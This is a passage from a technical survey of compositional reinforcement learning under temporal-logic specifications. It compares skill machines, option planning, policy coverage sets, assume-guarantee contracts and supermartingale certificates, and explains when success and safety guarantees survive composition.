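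| Share of negated terms | Observations | No slips | 30% slips | 50% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.34 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.34 |

Negation seems to be the weak point. Max and min return one of their inputs, but "not" adds and subtracts three learned values, so the errors in those values can build up. The first and last rows contain very few observations, but the middle three show the same trend. In the image-based game, where only one of the five tasks uses negation, the two methods performed almost identically at every slip probability.

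*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022), which noted the two kinds of slice, extends the algebra to random dynamics and discounted rewards. A lifelong agent faces one new task after another and reuses what it has learned. In random environments, a combined policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the paper gives a bound on how far it can fall short. The counterexample shows that a small store of value functions is not enough to guarantee an optimal policy in every such environment.

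### Avoidance and order

In the algebra, a task's reward depends only on where the episode ends. "Green and not yellow" therefore means "end in a place that is green and not yellow", so a robot may drive through a yellow zone on the way. Under the LTL formula ¬y U g, the robot must instead avoid yellow until it reaches green.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, add avoidance through penalties. They define two kinds of safe route:

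- A *minimum-violation* route reaches the goal while entering as few other labelled regions as possible.
- A *prioritized safety* route stays out of certain forbidden regions altogether, and then enters as few of the remaining ones as possible.

Each penalty level is C times as severe as the one below it. C must be at least the number of steps in the longest route the robot might need, so that a long detour is never worse than a violation. The table uses C = 100.

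| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Passing through a region that does not fit the task | −10 |
| Passing through a forbidden region | −1,000 |
| Ending at the chosen goal when it does not fit the task | −1,000 |
| Ending anywhere other than the chosen goal | −100,000 |

For minimum-violation routes, Leahy and colleagues prove that combining value functions with "and", "or" and "not" still gives the same behaviour as training on the combined task, if actions have deterministic outcomes and the stored values are optimal. But all unwanted regions count equally, so a robot may cross a yellow zone to avoid crossing both a red one and a blue one.

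Prioritized safety fixes this, but the reflection for "not" no longer works, so the agent has to learn tasks such as "not yellow" separately. Combining several of them can also fail. Suppose there are three routes to green: one through red, one through yellow, and one through both blue and purple. The stored route for "not yellow" goes through red, because it crosses only one other region, and the stored route for "not red" goes through yellow. A robot that has to avoid both colours needs the third route, which neither value function has stored, and it may then go back and forth forever. The guarantee therefore requires the agent to use only one such negated task at a time or to store additional routes.

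Leahy and colleagues also extended "and" and "or" to continuous actions, where the agent can't compare every action. For each goal, the agent takes the action of whichever stored policy has the lower value for "and", or the higher value for "or". This works with minimum-violation routes but not with prioritized safety. They demonstrated the method on a simulated robot that collects coloured objects, and reported example routes from the best of four training runs but no success rates. The penalties made training harder, so the agents first learned to reach goals without them.

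Penalties can't make the robot visit goals in order, because every episode ends at the first goal it accepts. The robot completes "green and blue" by reaching one place that is both colours, but to satisfy F g ∧ F b it has to visit two places, one green and one blue. Ordered tasks such as the running example therefore need a skill machine to switch between value functions.

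## How are composed skills put in order over time?

The running example, ¬y U (g ∧ F b), needs one skill to reach green without touching yellow and a second to reach blue afterward. A program can run the skill assigned to the automaton's current state and switch skills when the state changes. Methods of this kind differ in which skills they store and how they assign them to states.

### Skill primitives and constraints

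*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) builds the skill for each automaton state by combining extended value functions using "and", "or" and "not". Such combinations describe only where the robot ends up, so skill machines also track what happens on the way. The robot's state s becomes a pair (s, c), where c is the set of constraints it has broken since the current skill began. For example, the constraint for yellow, ŷ, is added to c when the robot drives into a yellow zone.

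The robot also gets an extra action that ends the skill. When the robot takes it, the goal reached is the set of propositions true at that moment, plus any constraints the robot has broken. A robot that goes straight to green reaches the goal {g}, while one that crosses yellow first reaches {g, ŷ}. The Boolean operators can therefore distinguish the two routes by their goals.

A skill primitive is the extended value function for ending with one particular proposition true or one particular constraint broken. All primitives have the same states, actions and dynamics, as the algebra requires. But each constraint doubles the number of possible values of c. The researchers track only one constraint in their office environment, which has ten propositions. Tracking one for each proposition would multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

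### Choosing a skill for each automaton state

For a new task, a program works out the skills as follows:

1. It runs value iteration on the automaton alone, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a discount for each transition.
2. In each automaton state, it picks the transition with the highest value. The skill has to bring about the condition for this transition.
3. It finds the transitions with a value of 0, which can't lead to success. The skill has to avoid their conditions along the way.
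4. It combines the primitives to match. Selecting goals directly, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof do, makes this step faster.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the running example gives these values:

| State | Label | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Start* | green | *Halfway* | 0.9 |
| *Start* | yellow | *Failed* | 0 |
| *Start* | anything else | *Start* | 0.81 |
| *Halfway* | blue | *Done* | 1 |
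| *Halfway* | anything else | *Halfway* | 0.9 |

The skill for *Start* is g ∧ ¬ŷ, which accepts the goal {g} but not {g, ŷ}. When the robot reaches green, the automaton moves to *Halfway*, the program empties c, and the skill becomes b, so the robot may now cross yellow. If the user wanted the ban on yellow to last until blue, yellow would lead from *Halfway* to *Failed*, and the second skill would be b ∧ ¬ŷ. Neither version requires further training.

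### When does a skill machine complete its task?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a skill machine completes its task, though not necessarily by the best route. The proof assumes that outcomes are deterministic, that the primitives are optimal, and that the agent can trigger every transition of the automaton from every state of the environment.

The last assumption can fail in simple tasks. The table above relies on zones never overlapping. Without this information, a translation program adds a transition from *Start* straight to *Done* for places that are both green and blue. This transition has a value of 1, so the robot would search for a place that doesn't exist. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report the same failure on the task "go to the office, but not before getting coffee". The program selected "coffee and office at once", and the agent failed completely. Their main office tasks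 avoid this problem by using the "next" operator, which requires the office visit to come strictly after the coffee.

In another test, one of the coffee machines was impossible to leave. The agent still went to the nearest machine, so it got stuck whenever that was the one it couldn't leave.

The proof also seems to miss a case where all the assumptions hold. An example is F (g ∧ (¬y U b)), which means "reach green, and from there reach blue without touching yellow". Touching yellow after green sends the automaton back to *Start*, so the robot can try again. This transition has a value of 0.81, so the program does not treat yellow as a constraint. If a yellow zone lies directly between green and blue, the robot drives into it, returns to green and repeats this forever, even if there is a way around it. StructLTL avoids this by also forbidding labels that send the automaton back to an earlier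 state.

### Office, image and continuous-control results

In the office grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 primitives for 100,000 steps, then tested the agent on four tasks without further training. One was to bring coffee and mail to the office without breaking any decorations. The agent performed close to optimally. Competing methods trained on the tasks themselves for 400,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning struggled with the coffee-and-mail task and never learned the longest one, which combined repeated deliveries with a patrol of four rooms.

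The agent can also keep learning on a specific task. While exploring, it takes the action with the highest value under either its new Q-function, multiplied by γ, or the composed skill, multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the composed skill has a weight of 0.1, so it guides the agent mostly early on, before the new values have grown. This version performed best whenever the zero-shot agent was not already optimal. It also learned optimal policies for both failed coffee tasks.

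In a game with image inputs, the zero-shot agent was close to optimal on average. It sometimes failed on tasks with difficult constraints, such as "collect blue objects or squares, but never blue squares", because errors in the learned primitives accumulated.

In the continuous-control test, a simulated robot with 60 sensor readings had to visit buttons and cylinders and sometimes avoid blue regions. The researchers show successful routes for six tasks but give no success rates, so the test shows that the robot can complete these tasks but not how reliably.

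### Two doors with different onward costs

A sequence of skills can be inefficient even if each skill is optimal for its own subtask. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates this with a room that has two exits. Suppose a robot has to leave the room and reach a goal next door in as few steps as possible. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 steps from the lower one.

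| Route | Cost to the door | Cost from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper door | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower door | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A skill trained only to leave the room takes the lower door. The next skill takes the shortest path from there, but the total path length is 8 instead of 6. The combined policy is called recursively optimal because each part is optimal given the parts it uses. The extra length can be arbitrarily large, since the first skill's training doesn't account for the distance beyond the door.

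Skill machines and myopic conditioned policies both have this weakness. In the running example, the green zones are the doors.

Dietterich points out that the first skill would choose correctly if it received the right value for each exit, here −2 and −6. These values are hard to obtain because they depend on everything that happens later. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) proposes that the higher-level routine pass them to the skill while the agent is running.

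### Planning over options

Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, include the environment in the plan. Their method, LOF, learns one option for each subgoal. An option is a skill with its own stopping condition, and LOF also records the expected reward R_o(s) for running option o from state s until it stops. Value iteration then covers every pair of automaton state f and environment state s. Without discounting or outside events, the value of an option is

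Q(f, s, o) = R_o(s) + max over o′ of Q(f′, s_o, o′)

where s_o is the state in which the option ends and f′ is the automaton state at that point. If each door is a separate subgoal, the upper door scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower one −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot takes the upper door.

A new task requires a new plan but no new experience in the environment. LOF needed 10 to 50 rounds of planning in tests with a delivery grid and two simulated robot arms. A version that used Q-learning for the high-level plan needed about 50 to 250. A greedy agent that always chose the next subgoal that was easiest to reach needed no planning, but it took worse routes when the task allowed a choice.

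Araki and colleagues prove that LOF completes the task and earns as much reward as the best possible policy under these main conditions:

- Each subgoal corresponds to exactly one state of the environment.
- Every option reaches its subgoal.
- The agent can always finish the task by achieving subgoals, whatever happens outside its control.
- It knows from the start which outside events will occur, such as a cancelled delivery.

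The first condition did not hold for the robot arms, whose subgoals were spherical regions. A competing method that learned a separate policy for each automaton state eventually achieved higher reward, though it took about ten times as much training. Araki and colleagues suggest that it learned to swing the arm through the regions more efficiently.

LOF only penalizes the agent for breaking a prohibition, so the agent may break one if the task is otherwise impossible. The basic version keeps the same prohibitions throughout a task, so it can't handle the running example, where the ban on yellow ends when the agent reaches green. A more general version uses a second automaton to track the prohibitions and trains each option for every state of that automaton.

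### Reusing only the skills that fit

Each option in LTL-Transfer keeps one condition true until another becomes true. Liu and colleagues propose two rules for deciding whether an option fits a transition in a new task.

The *constrained* rule accepts an option only if the transition allows everything the option's conditions allow. For "reach blue and reach green", it rejects a plain "reach green" option because the robot might visit blue on the way, which would trigger a different transition. The *relaxed* rule accepts this option because an early visit to blue does no harm. Both rules reject the plain "reach green" option in the running example because that task bans yellow.

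If several options fit, the agent runs the one most likely to trigger the transition. If that fails, it tries the next. The algorithm always stops, and whenever it reports success, the agent has completed the task. But the algorithm does not compare how long the rest of the task would take after each option, so it can choose one that leads to a longer route. Liu and colleagues leave optimal solutions to future work.

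In tests with 50 training formulas, the agent succeeded more often under the relaxed rule than under the constrained one. When it failed under the constrained rule, it had usually found no complete path and so did not start, whereas under the relaxed rule it more often ran out of safe options partway through. LTL2Action, trained on the same 50 formulas, made irrecoverable mistakes about as often as an agent that acted at random, but this is a harsh test for a network that normally trains on a new random formula in every episode.

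Liu and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot with an arm in a lab divided into 25 cells. It trained in simulation on two tasks, fetching a book before going to desk A and fetching juice before going to desk B. It then completed eight new tasks that required delivering both items in various orders. It did not attempt two others with stricter ordering, because no stored option guaranteed that it would avoid the forbidden places. A skill machine could instead try to build the missing skill from its primitives.

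### A set of policies for every combination of exits

In *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) calculate the value of each exit for the current task and choose actions accordingly. An exit is any state where a proposition becomes true. Each exit has its own feature that is 1 when the robot reaches it and normally 0 otherwise. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) of a policy π then give the discounted probability of leaving through each exit.

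Before any task arrives, the agent learns a convex coverage set of policies for these features. For a new automaton, a program calculates a weight w_j(u) for reaching exit e_j in automaton state u. The weight is 1 if this completes the task. Otherwise, it is

w_j(u) = max over a and π of w(u_j) · ψ^π(e_j, a)

where u_j is the automaton state after the exit's label. The program repeats this calculation until the weights settle. The agent then applies generalized policy improvement with the weights for its current automaton state.

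Suppose a reward k steps away is worth 0.9^k. The weights for the upper and lower doors are then 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53. From the robot's position, the upper door is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.81 = 0.53 and the lower door is worth 0.9² × 0.53 = 0.43. The robot therefore takes the upper door.

Kuric and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every automaton over the same propositions, even if actions have random outcomes. The proof assumes that the coverage set is complete, that at most one proposition is true at a time, and that propositions are true only at exits. Optimal here means maximizing discounted reward, not satisfaction probability.

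In deterministic environments, one policy per exit is enough for an optimal plan, but the larger coverage set can do better when outcomes are random. In the Double Slit environment, the agent moves right across a grid while wind blows it up or down, and it may finish at either of two exits. The best strategy is to commit to an exit as late as possible. LOF has one option for each exit, so it has to commit at the start. It averaged a total reward of −22.7, compared with −19.7 for the coverage set, though results varied widely for both. LOF's optimality theorem does not exclude random outcomes, but this example suggests that it should.

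Kuric and colleagues also compared the methods in two deterministic grids. In an office with two coffee machines, two mail points and two offices, LOF took a longer route than necessary on the task "get coffee and mail in any order, then go to an office". The coverage set led to the optimal route. Planning was also cheaper, because the program evaluates only the exits and not every state:

| Grid | States | Exits | Stored policies | Calculations per automaton state, LOF | Calculations per automaton state, coverage set |
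|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 225 | 4 | 15 | 900 | 60 |
| Office | 121 | 6 | 12 | 726 | 72 |

Training used 8,000 steps for each stored policy, but an environment with many exits could require too many policies. Kuric and colleagues suggest either storing only some of the policies, which gives up optimality but limits the loss, or dividing the environment into smaller areas.

The paper's experiments use only grids. For continuous environments, it suggests treating a connected region, such as a whole green zone, as a single exit. But the distance to blue depends on where the robot enters the green zone, so using a single weight for the zone would cause a smaller version of the two-door problem.

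## Do guarantees on subskills survive composition?

The answer depends on what the guarantee covers. Researchers prove three different things about a policy:

- *Optimality* means that no other policy earns more reward. An optimal policy can still fail often if the task is hard.
- A bound on *satisfaction probability* means that the policy completes the task with at least a stated chance, such as 0.95. Another policy may do better.
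- A *safety* guarantee limits the chance of ever entering a forbidden state. A robot that never moves can meet it without doing anything useful.

Most composition methods aim at optimality or something close to it:

| Method | Optimality | Satisfaction probability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | No worse than any stored policy | None | None |
| Boolean task algebra | Yes, if outcomes are deterministic | Certain success, if the final reward is also high enough | None |
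| Skill machines | No | Certain success, if outcomes are deterministic and other conditions hold | Only as part of completing the task |
| Logical Options Framework | Yes, under strict conditions | Certain success, under the same conditions | Only a penalty for violations |
| Coverage set of policies | Yes, for discounted reward | None | None |

None of them guarantees a probability of success, such as 0.95, in an environment with random outcomes. Specification-conditioned policies offer even weaker guarantees for a new formula. GenZ-LTL's safety constraint holds only in an idealised training problem, and the theorem about automaton embeddings shows only that a good policy exists.

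With the right reward, a value function equals the probability that the policy satisfies its specification. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves this for tasks that require reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. But a trained network only estimates the value function, so an estimate of 0.95 may be higher than the true probability.

### When success rates multiply

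Suppose a robot runs two skills in a row. The first ends in a set of states E with probability at least p₁, and the second succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in E. The robot then completes both with probability at least p₁p₂. The skills don't have to be independent, because the bound p₂ holds wherever in E the first skill ends.

| Number of skills | Overall bound if each has 0.99 | Needed from each for 0.95 overall |
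|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.999 |

Safety bounds multiply in the same way, as long as "success" means reaching E without entering a forbidden state. However, a sequence of optimal skills may not be optimal overall. In the room with two doors, running two optimal skills in sequence gave a longer route than necessary.

### Testing a skill from the wrong places

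The condition "from every state in E" is easy to overlook when a skill is tested only by its average success rate. In the running example, suppose the skill for reaching blue succeeds in 99% of tests from random positions on the floor. All the failures start in a narrow gap beside one green zone. The gap covers 1% of the floor, and the robot always gets stuck there. If the green skill also succeeds 99% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives about a 98% chance of completing the task. But if the green skill always leaves the robot in that gap, the robot never completes the task.

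Both test results are correct, but the blue skill's result is an average over the wrong starting states. If the green skill ends in any given area at most k times as often as the tests started there, the blue skill's failure rate is at most k times the measured one. At k = 10, a 1% failure rate could become 10%. In the example k is 100, so the bound is useless. In continuous environments k can be even larger, since a skill that stops at the edge of a zone ends in positions that random tests almost never include. The robot may also arrive at speed, while the tests started from rest.

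One remedy is to test the blue skill from the states in which the green skill ends. The result applies only to that pair, so the blue skill must be tested again if it follows a different skill. The alternative is to require a success rate that holds from every state in which the skill may start.

### Entry conditions and the high-level model

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) makes a success guarantee part of the definition of a skill. Each skill c has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a policy. From every entry state, the policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p_c. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that see only part of the environment, and adds a full proof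 and more experiments.

Skills compose if each skill's exit set lies either entirely inside or entirely outside every other skill's entry set. If the two sets overlapped only partially, the next skill could start from some exit states but not others.

A program then builds a small MDP, called the high-level model. Each state is a group of environment states from which the same skills can start, and each action is a skill. Choosing skill c leads to the next group with probability p_c and to a permanent failure state with probability 1 − p_c. A meta-policy chooses which skill to run in each group.

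The main theorem is that if every skill meets its requirement, the robot completes the real task with at least the probability that the model predicts:

Pr(task completed in the environment) ≥ Pr(goal reached in the model)

In the proof, the meta-policy is assumed to always make the same choices, so the probability of a path through the model is the product of its p_c values. The real robot follows the same path with at least that probability, because each skill's bound holds from whatever state the previous skill left. Different paths correspond to different runs, so their probabilities can be added.

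The guarantee applies to the probability of satisfying the specification. It also covers safety along the way if entering a forbidden state counts as failure, but it doesn't ensure that the route is optimal. It requires a reliable signal that a skill has reached its exit, and any memory a skill uses must be reset each time the skill starts.

### Revising the requirements

Neary and colleagues use an optimisation program to set p_c, the reliability required of each skill. The program searches for the values with the lowest total that still allow some meta-policy to reach the goal with the required probability. Skills that the meta-policy doesn't use need no training.

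The training loop works as follows:

1. The program sets a requirement for each skill.
2. It trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement.
3. It estimates that skill's success rate from test runs.
4. It solves the optimisation again, now minimising the total improvement still needed. No requirement can fall below a rate that the skill has already reached. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its requirement can't exceed that rate either.

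The loop ends when the model predicts the required overall probability or when no set of requirements can achieve it.

In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid labyrinth with a success probability of at least 95%. Each action had a 10% chance of going wrong, and touching lava ended the run. The shortest route needed four skills and passed through rooms with lava. The skill for the upper lava room had to succeed 97% of the time, but it reached only 88% after the maximum 500,000 training steps. The program then lowered that requirement and switched to a route without lava, for which it trained five other skills. Each needed a success rate of about 99% to meet the overall target, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95.

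The composed agent met the overall target in under two million steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth took about 30 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair because only the composed agent received the entry and exit conditions.

When the agent received camera-like images instead of exact positions, the lava skill had a 94% success rate. The model predicted an overall success rate of 91%, and the program again selected the detour. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth. The entry conditions limited the ball's speed as well as its position, so one skill could not end with the ball moving too fast for the next. The composed agent met the target after 450,000 steps, while the single policy still had not met it after 13 million.

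The last experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The agent trained three skills in the first labyrinth and reused two of them in the second. It already had every skill it needed for the fourth, and before it took a step there, the program predicted that it would meet the target.

### Estimated rates are not verified ones

The theorem requires the worst success rate over all entry states. In the grid, Neary and colleagues estimated each skill's rate from 300 runs that started from randomly chosen entry states, which gives an average. A skill that fails from one rare entry state could still have an estimated rate close to 1.

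The number of runs is also small for such high targets. A skill with a true average success rate of 0.99 would succeed in all 300 runs about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score is only modest evidence that the true rate is above 0.99.

The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states. The model's predictions closely matched the overall success rates measured in the grid, so the estimates were good enough to choose routes and decide what to train. However, the theorem proves only that the system is verified if its skills are, and nobody verified the skills.

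### Contracts for teams

A requirement of this form is an *assume-guarantee* contract: the assumption is that the skill starts in an entry state, and the guarantee is that it reaches an exit state with a given probability. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends this to teams whose members have different abilities. Any agent that meets a contract can replace another without changes to the rest of the team's policies.

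A program splits the team's automaton into one contract for each transition. Each contract includes a time limit, a success probability that must hold from every entry state, and a rule for choosing the next event. Klukas and Neary prove that if two components each satisfy their contract and no agent gets incompatible jobs, the combination satisfies both contracts. The proof is short because each requirement concerns only one event and the combination leaves the policy for that event unchanged.

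Most of the difficulty comes from assuming that only one event is in progress at a time and that idle agents don't interfere with working ones. The second assumption holds in the test maze, where a chess king, a knight and a rook press plates to open gates, because pieces can share a square, but real robots in a corridor would block each other.

Moves in the maze went wrong 20% of the time. After about 0.9 million steps on the original route, the king succeeded at its first plate 1% of the time and at reaching the throne 55% of the time. The program changed the route and gave some of the plates to the knight and the rook. In the final round, the estimated success rates on the new route were between 98% and 100%. In three other grid worlds, every final evaluation run succeeded, with five training seeds per world. Competing methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train. In some worlds,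 though, this method's episodes were somewhat longer because its agents never work on two events at once.

Klukas and Neary state that their measured success rates "are not certified lower bounds". More test runs would reduce the statistical error, but a certificate also requires a bound that holds across the whole entry set.

### Supermartingale certificates

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiRL, which turns a task into a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task, such as getting from one room to another without touching a wall. DiRL trains a policy for each edge and joins the policies along a path. It offers no formal guarantee, because its rewards may only approximate the specification and reinforcement learning may not find an optimal policy in a continuous environment.

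Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, add a certificate to each edge. Their method, CLAPS, trains a second function V alongside the policy. V is a *reach-avoid supermartingale* if it meets these conditions for some λ above 1 and β below 1:

- V is never negative, and it stays above some fixed positive number outside the target.
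- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is at most β times its current value.

V acts as a danger score that falls on average, so it can climb from 1 to λ in at most a fraction 1/λ of runs. Because V keeps falling on average, the robot eventually reaches either the target or a state where V is at least λ. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every starting state.

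For example, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 4, with green at square 0, yellow at square 4 and the robot starting at square 1. Each step moves the robot one square towards green with probability 0.8 or one square towards yellow with probability 0.2. Let V double with each square, taking the values 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Between the two ends, the expected next value is 0.8 × ½V + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V, so β is 0.8. Since λ is 8, the robot reaches green safely with probability at least 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

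Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound:

1 − β^N / λ

N is (λ − 1) divided by the most that V can rise in one step, rounded down. V takes at least N steps to become dangerous, and its expected value shrinks with each step. In the corridor V can rise by at most 4 per step, so N is 1 and the bound is 1 − 0.8/8 = 0.90. The improvement grows with λ. For example, with β = 0.99, a largest rise of 0.5 and λ = 100, the bound is about 0.999 instead of 0.99.

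The robot's true chance of success in the corridor is about 0.988. For the same policy, a steeper V that triples with each square raises even the simple bound to 0.963. A low certified bound may therefore result from a poor certificate even when the policy is good.

### Multiplying certificates along a path

CLAPS accepts tasks written in SPECTRL, a language with four constructions: "achieve" a condition, do a task while "ensuring" a condition, do one task and then another, or do one task "or" another. The running example becomes "achieve green, ensuring not yellow; then achieve blue". CLAPS translates the task into a graph and works through the nodes in order, starting with a bound of 1 at the first node. For each edge into a node, it searches for the highest success probability it can certify and multiplies this by the bound for the edge's starting node. It keeps the largest product as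 the new node's bound, and skips edges from nodes whose bound is already below the target.

The bounds multiply because the target region of one edge is the starting region of the next, and the supermartingale covers that whole region.

The test was a square divided into nine rooms, with random noise added to every move. Žikelić and colleagues first tried to certify one policy for the whole trip from the first room to the opposite corner. This failed, and a policy trained on the whole trip sometimes hit a wall. They then split the task into edges between rooms and allowed four hours for each edge. The certified bounds ranged from 57.7% to 75.1%, and some edges had no certificate when the time ran out. The best complete path had three edges with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole task.

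The certificates prove only that the success rate along this path is at least 33%. The true rate may be much higher, since none of the plotted runs entered an unsafe area. An overall bound of 95% over three edges would need a bound of about 98.3% on each.

The method also requires knowing how the environment responds to each action and how the noise is distributed, which a robot that learns only from experience doesn't know. The test environment has only two state variables, the robot's horizontal and vertical position, whereas a walking robot has dozens. CLAPS may find no certified policy, and SPECTRL can't express endless tasks such as "keep returning to blue forever".

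### When exact values still fail

In a deterministic environment there is no probability to bound, since a plan either satisfies the task or doesn't. Control theorists often score a run by its best or worst moment instead of adding up rewards. Let g(s) be 1 in a green zone and −1 elsewhere, and let q(s) be −1 in a yellow zone and 1 elsewhere. The score for "avoid yellow until green" is

max over t of min( g(s_t), min over k < t of q(s_k) )

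A run scores 1 if it satisfies the task and −1 if it doesn't. The value of a state is the best score the robot can achieve from it.

*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value of a complex temporal-logic task splits exactly into a graph of simpler values. For the running example, a program first computes V_b, the value of "eventually blue", then solves "avoid yellow until green" with g replaced by the smaller of g and V_b. A green zone from which the robot can't reach blue no longer counts as a success, so the calculation accounts for the hand-over between skills. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (also by Sharpless and colleagues) proves similar results for pairs of goals and for a goal combined with a permanent ban. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial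 Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends such results to environments with an opponent.

Choosing the highest-valued action at every step can fail even when the values are exact. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where each action chooses the next state and the task is to reach state 1 eventually. Success remains possible after any action, so every action has the highest possible Q-value. A robot can therefore keep choosing state 0, taking a highest-valued action each time, and never finish. Discounting would prevent this, but the scores above have no discount. The paper fixes the problem by adding a timer and aiming for the best score in the shortest possible time.

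They also use the Q-function to filter another policy's actions, replacing an action only when it would make the task impossible to complete. In a test with a small drone, a filter for safety alone kept the drone safe but let it violate the rest of the specification. The filter for the full specification ensured that the drone satisfied all of it. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics and exact values, so a filter built from a learned Q-function is only as reliable as the network.

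### Why "and", "or" and "not" lose the certificate

A sequence runs each stored policy unchanged, but logical composition creates a new policy by taking the larger or smaller of two Q-functions. The new policy may follow one skill at one step and the other at the next. A supermartingale falls on average under the policy it was trained with but may rise under another, so the bound no longer applies.

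Approximation errors can cause serious problems. For example, a robot stands in a corridor with a green zone at the left end and a blue zone at the right. It has one reliable skill for reaching each zone, and its task is "reach green or blue". The table gives the values at two neighbouring squares in the middle.

| Square | Going left, for green: exact | Learned | Going right, for blue: exact | Learned |
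|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left square | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Right square | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When run alone, the green skill always goes left and the blue skill always goes right, so each reaches its zone every time. A robot that follows the larger learned value goes right from the left square and left from the right square, so it moves back and forth forever, even though no learned value is off by more than 0.01. Both certificates are still true, but they apply to the policies of the separate skills, which the robot isn't following.

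Guarantees are easy to preserve under "or" if the robot chooses one skill at the start and sticks with it, because a certificate for "green" is then also a certificate for "green or blue". Žikelić and colleagues do this when they follow a single path through the graph. However, the robot then can't switch when the other zone turns out to be closer.

Guarantees on two subskills give a guarantee on their conjunction only when they hold for the same policy. If one policy reaches green with probability at least 0.95 and avoids yellow with probability at least 0.99, it does both with probability at least 0.94, because the probabilities of failure add up to at most 0.06. If the guarantees are for two different policies, the one that reaches green may drive straight through yellow, and the one that avoids yellow may stand still. Neither guarantee gives any information about a policy that does both,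 or shows that one exists.

Negation turns a lower bound on success into an upper bound. If a policy reaches green with probability at least 0.95, it stays out of green with probability at most 0.05. This limits how well that policy can perform "not green", but a user would want a lower bound on how well some other policy performs it. The task algebra's formula for "not" has the same problem because it subtracts the stored value, so a stored value that is guaranteed not to be too high can produce a negated value that is too high.

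The algebra's optimality result is an exception because it holds exactly under all three operations, but it requires deterministic outcomes and perfect values. If each stored value is wrong by at most ε, the results of "and" and "or" are also wrong by at most ε, while the result of "not" can be wrong by 3ε because it combines three stored values. As in the corridor example, even a small ε can change which action the robot takes.

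The languages backed by proofs reflect these difficulties. SPECTRL has no "and" for joining two tasks, but it can require a condition to hold throughout a task. The language of So and colleagues likewise allows a temporal task to be joined only with a condition on the current state, apart from one pattern for endless tasks. Both allow "not" only within such conditions.

Some tasks can be rewritten to fit. "Visit green and blue" becomes "green and then blue, or blue and then green", which needs only sequences and a choice. "Reach green and avoid yellow" can become a single reach-avoid task, but that task needs its own policy and certificate, so the robot can't do it zero-shot from the two skills it already has.
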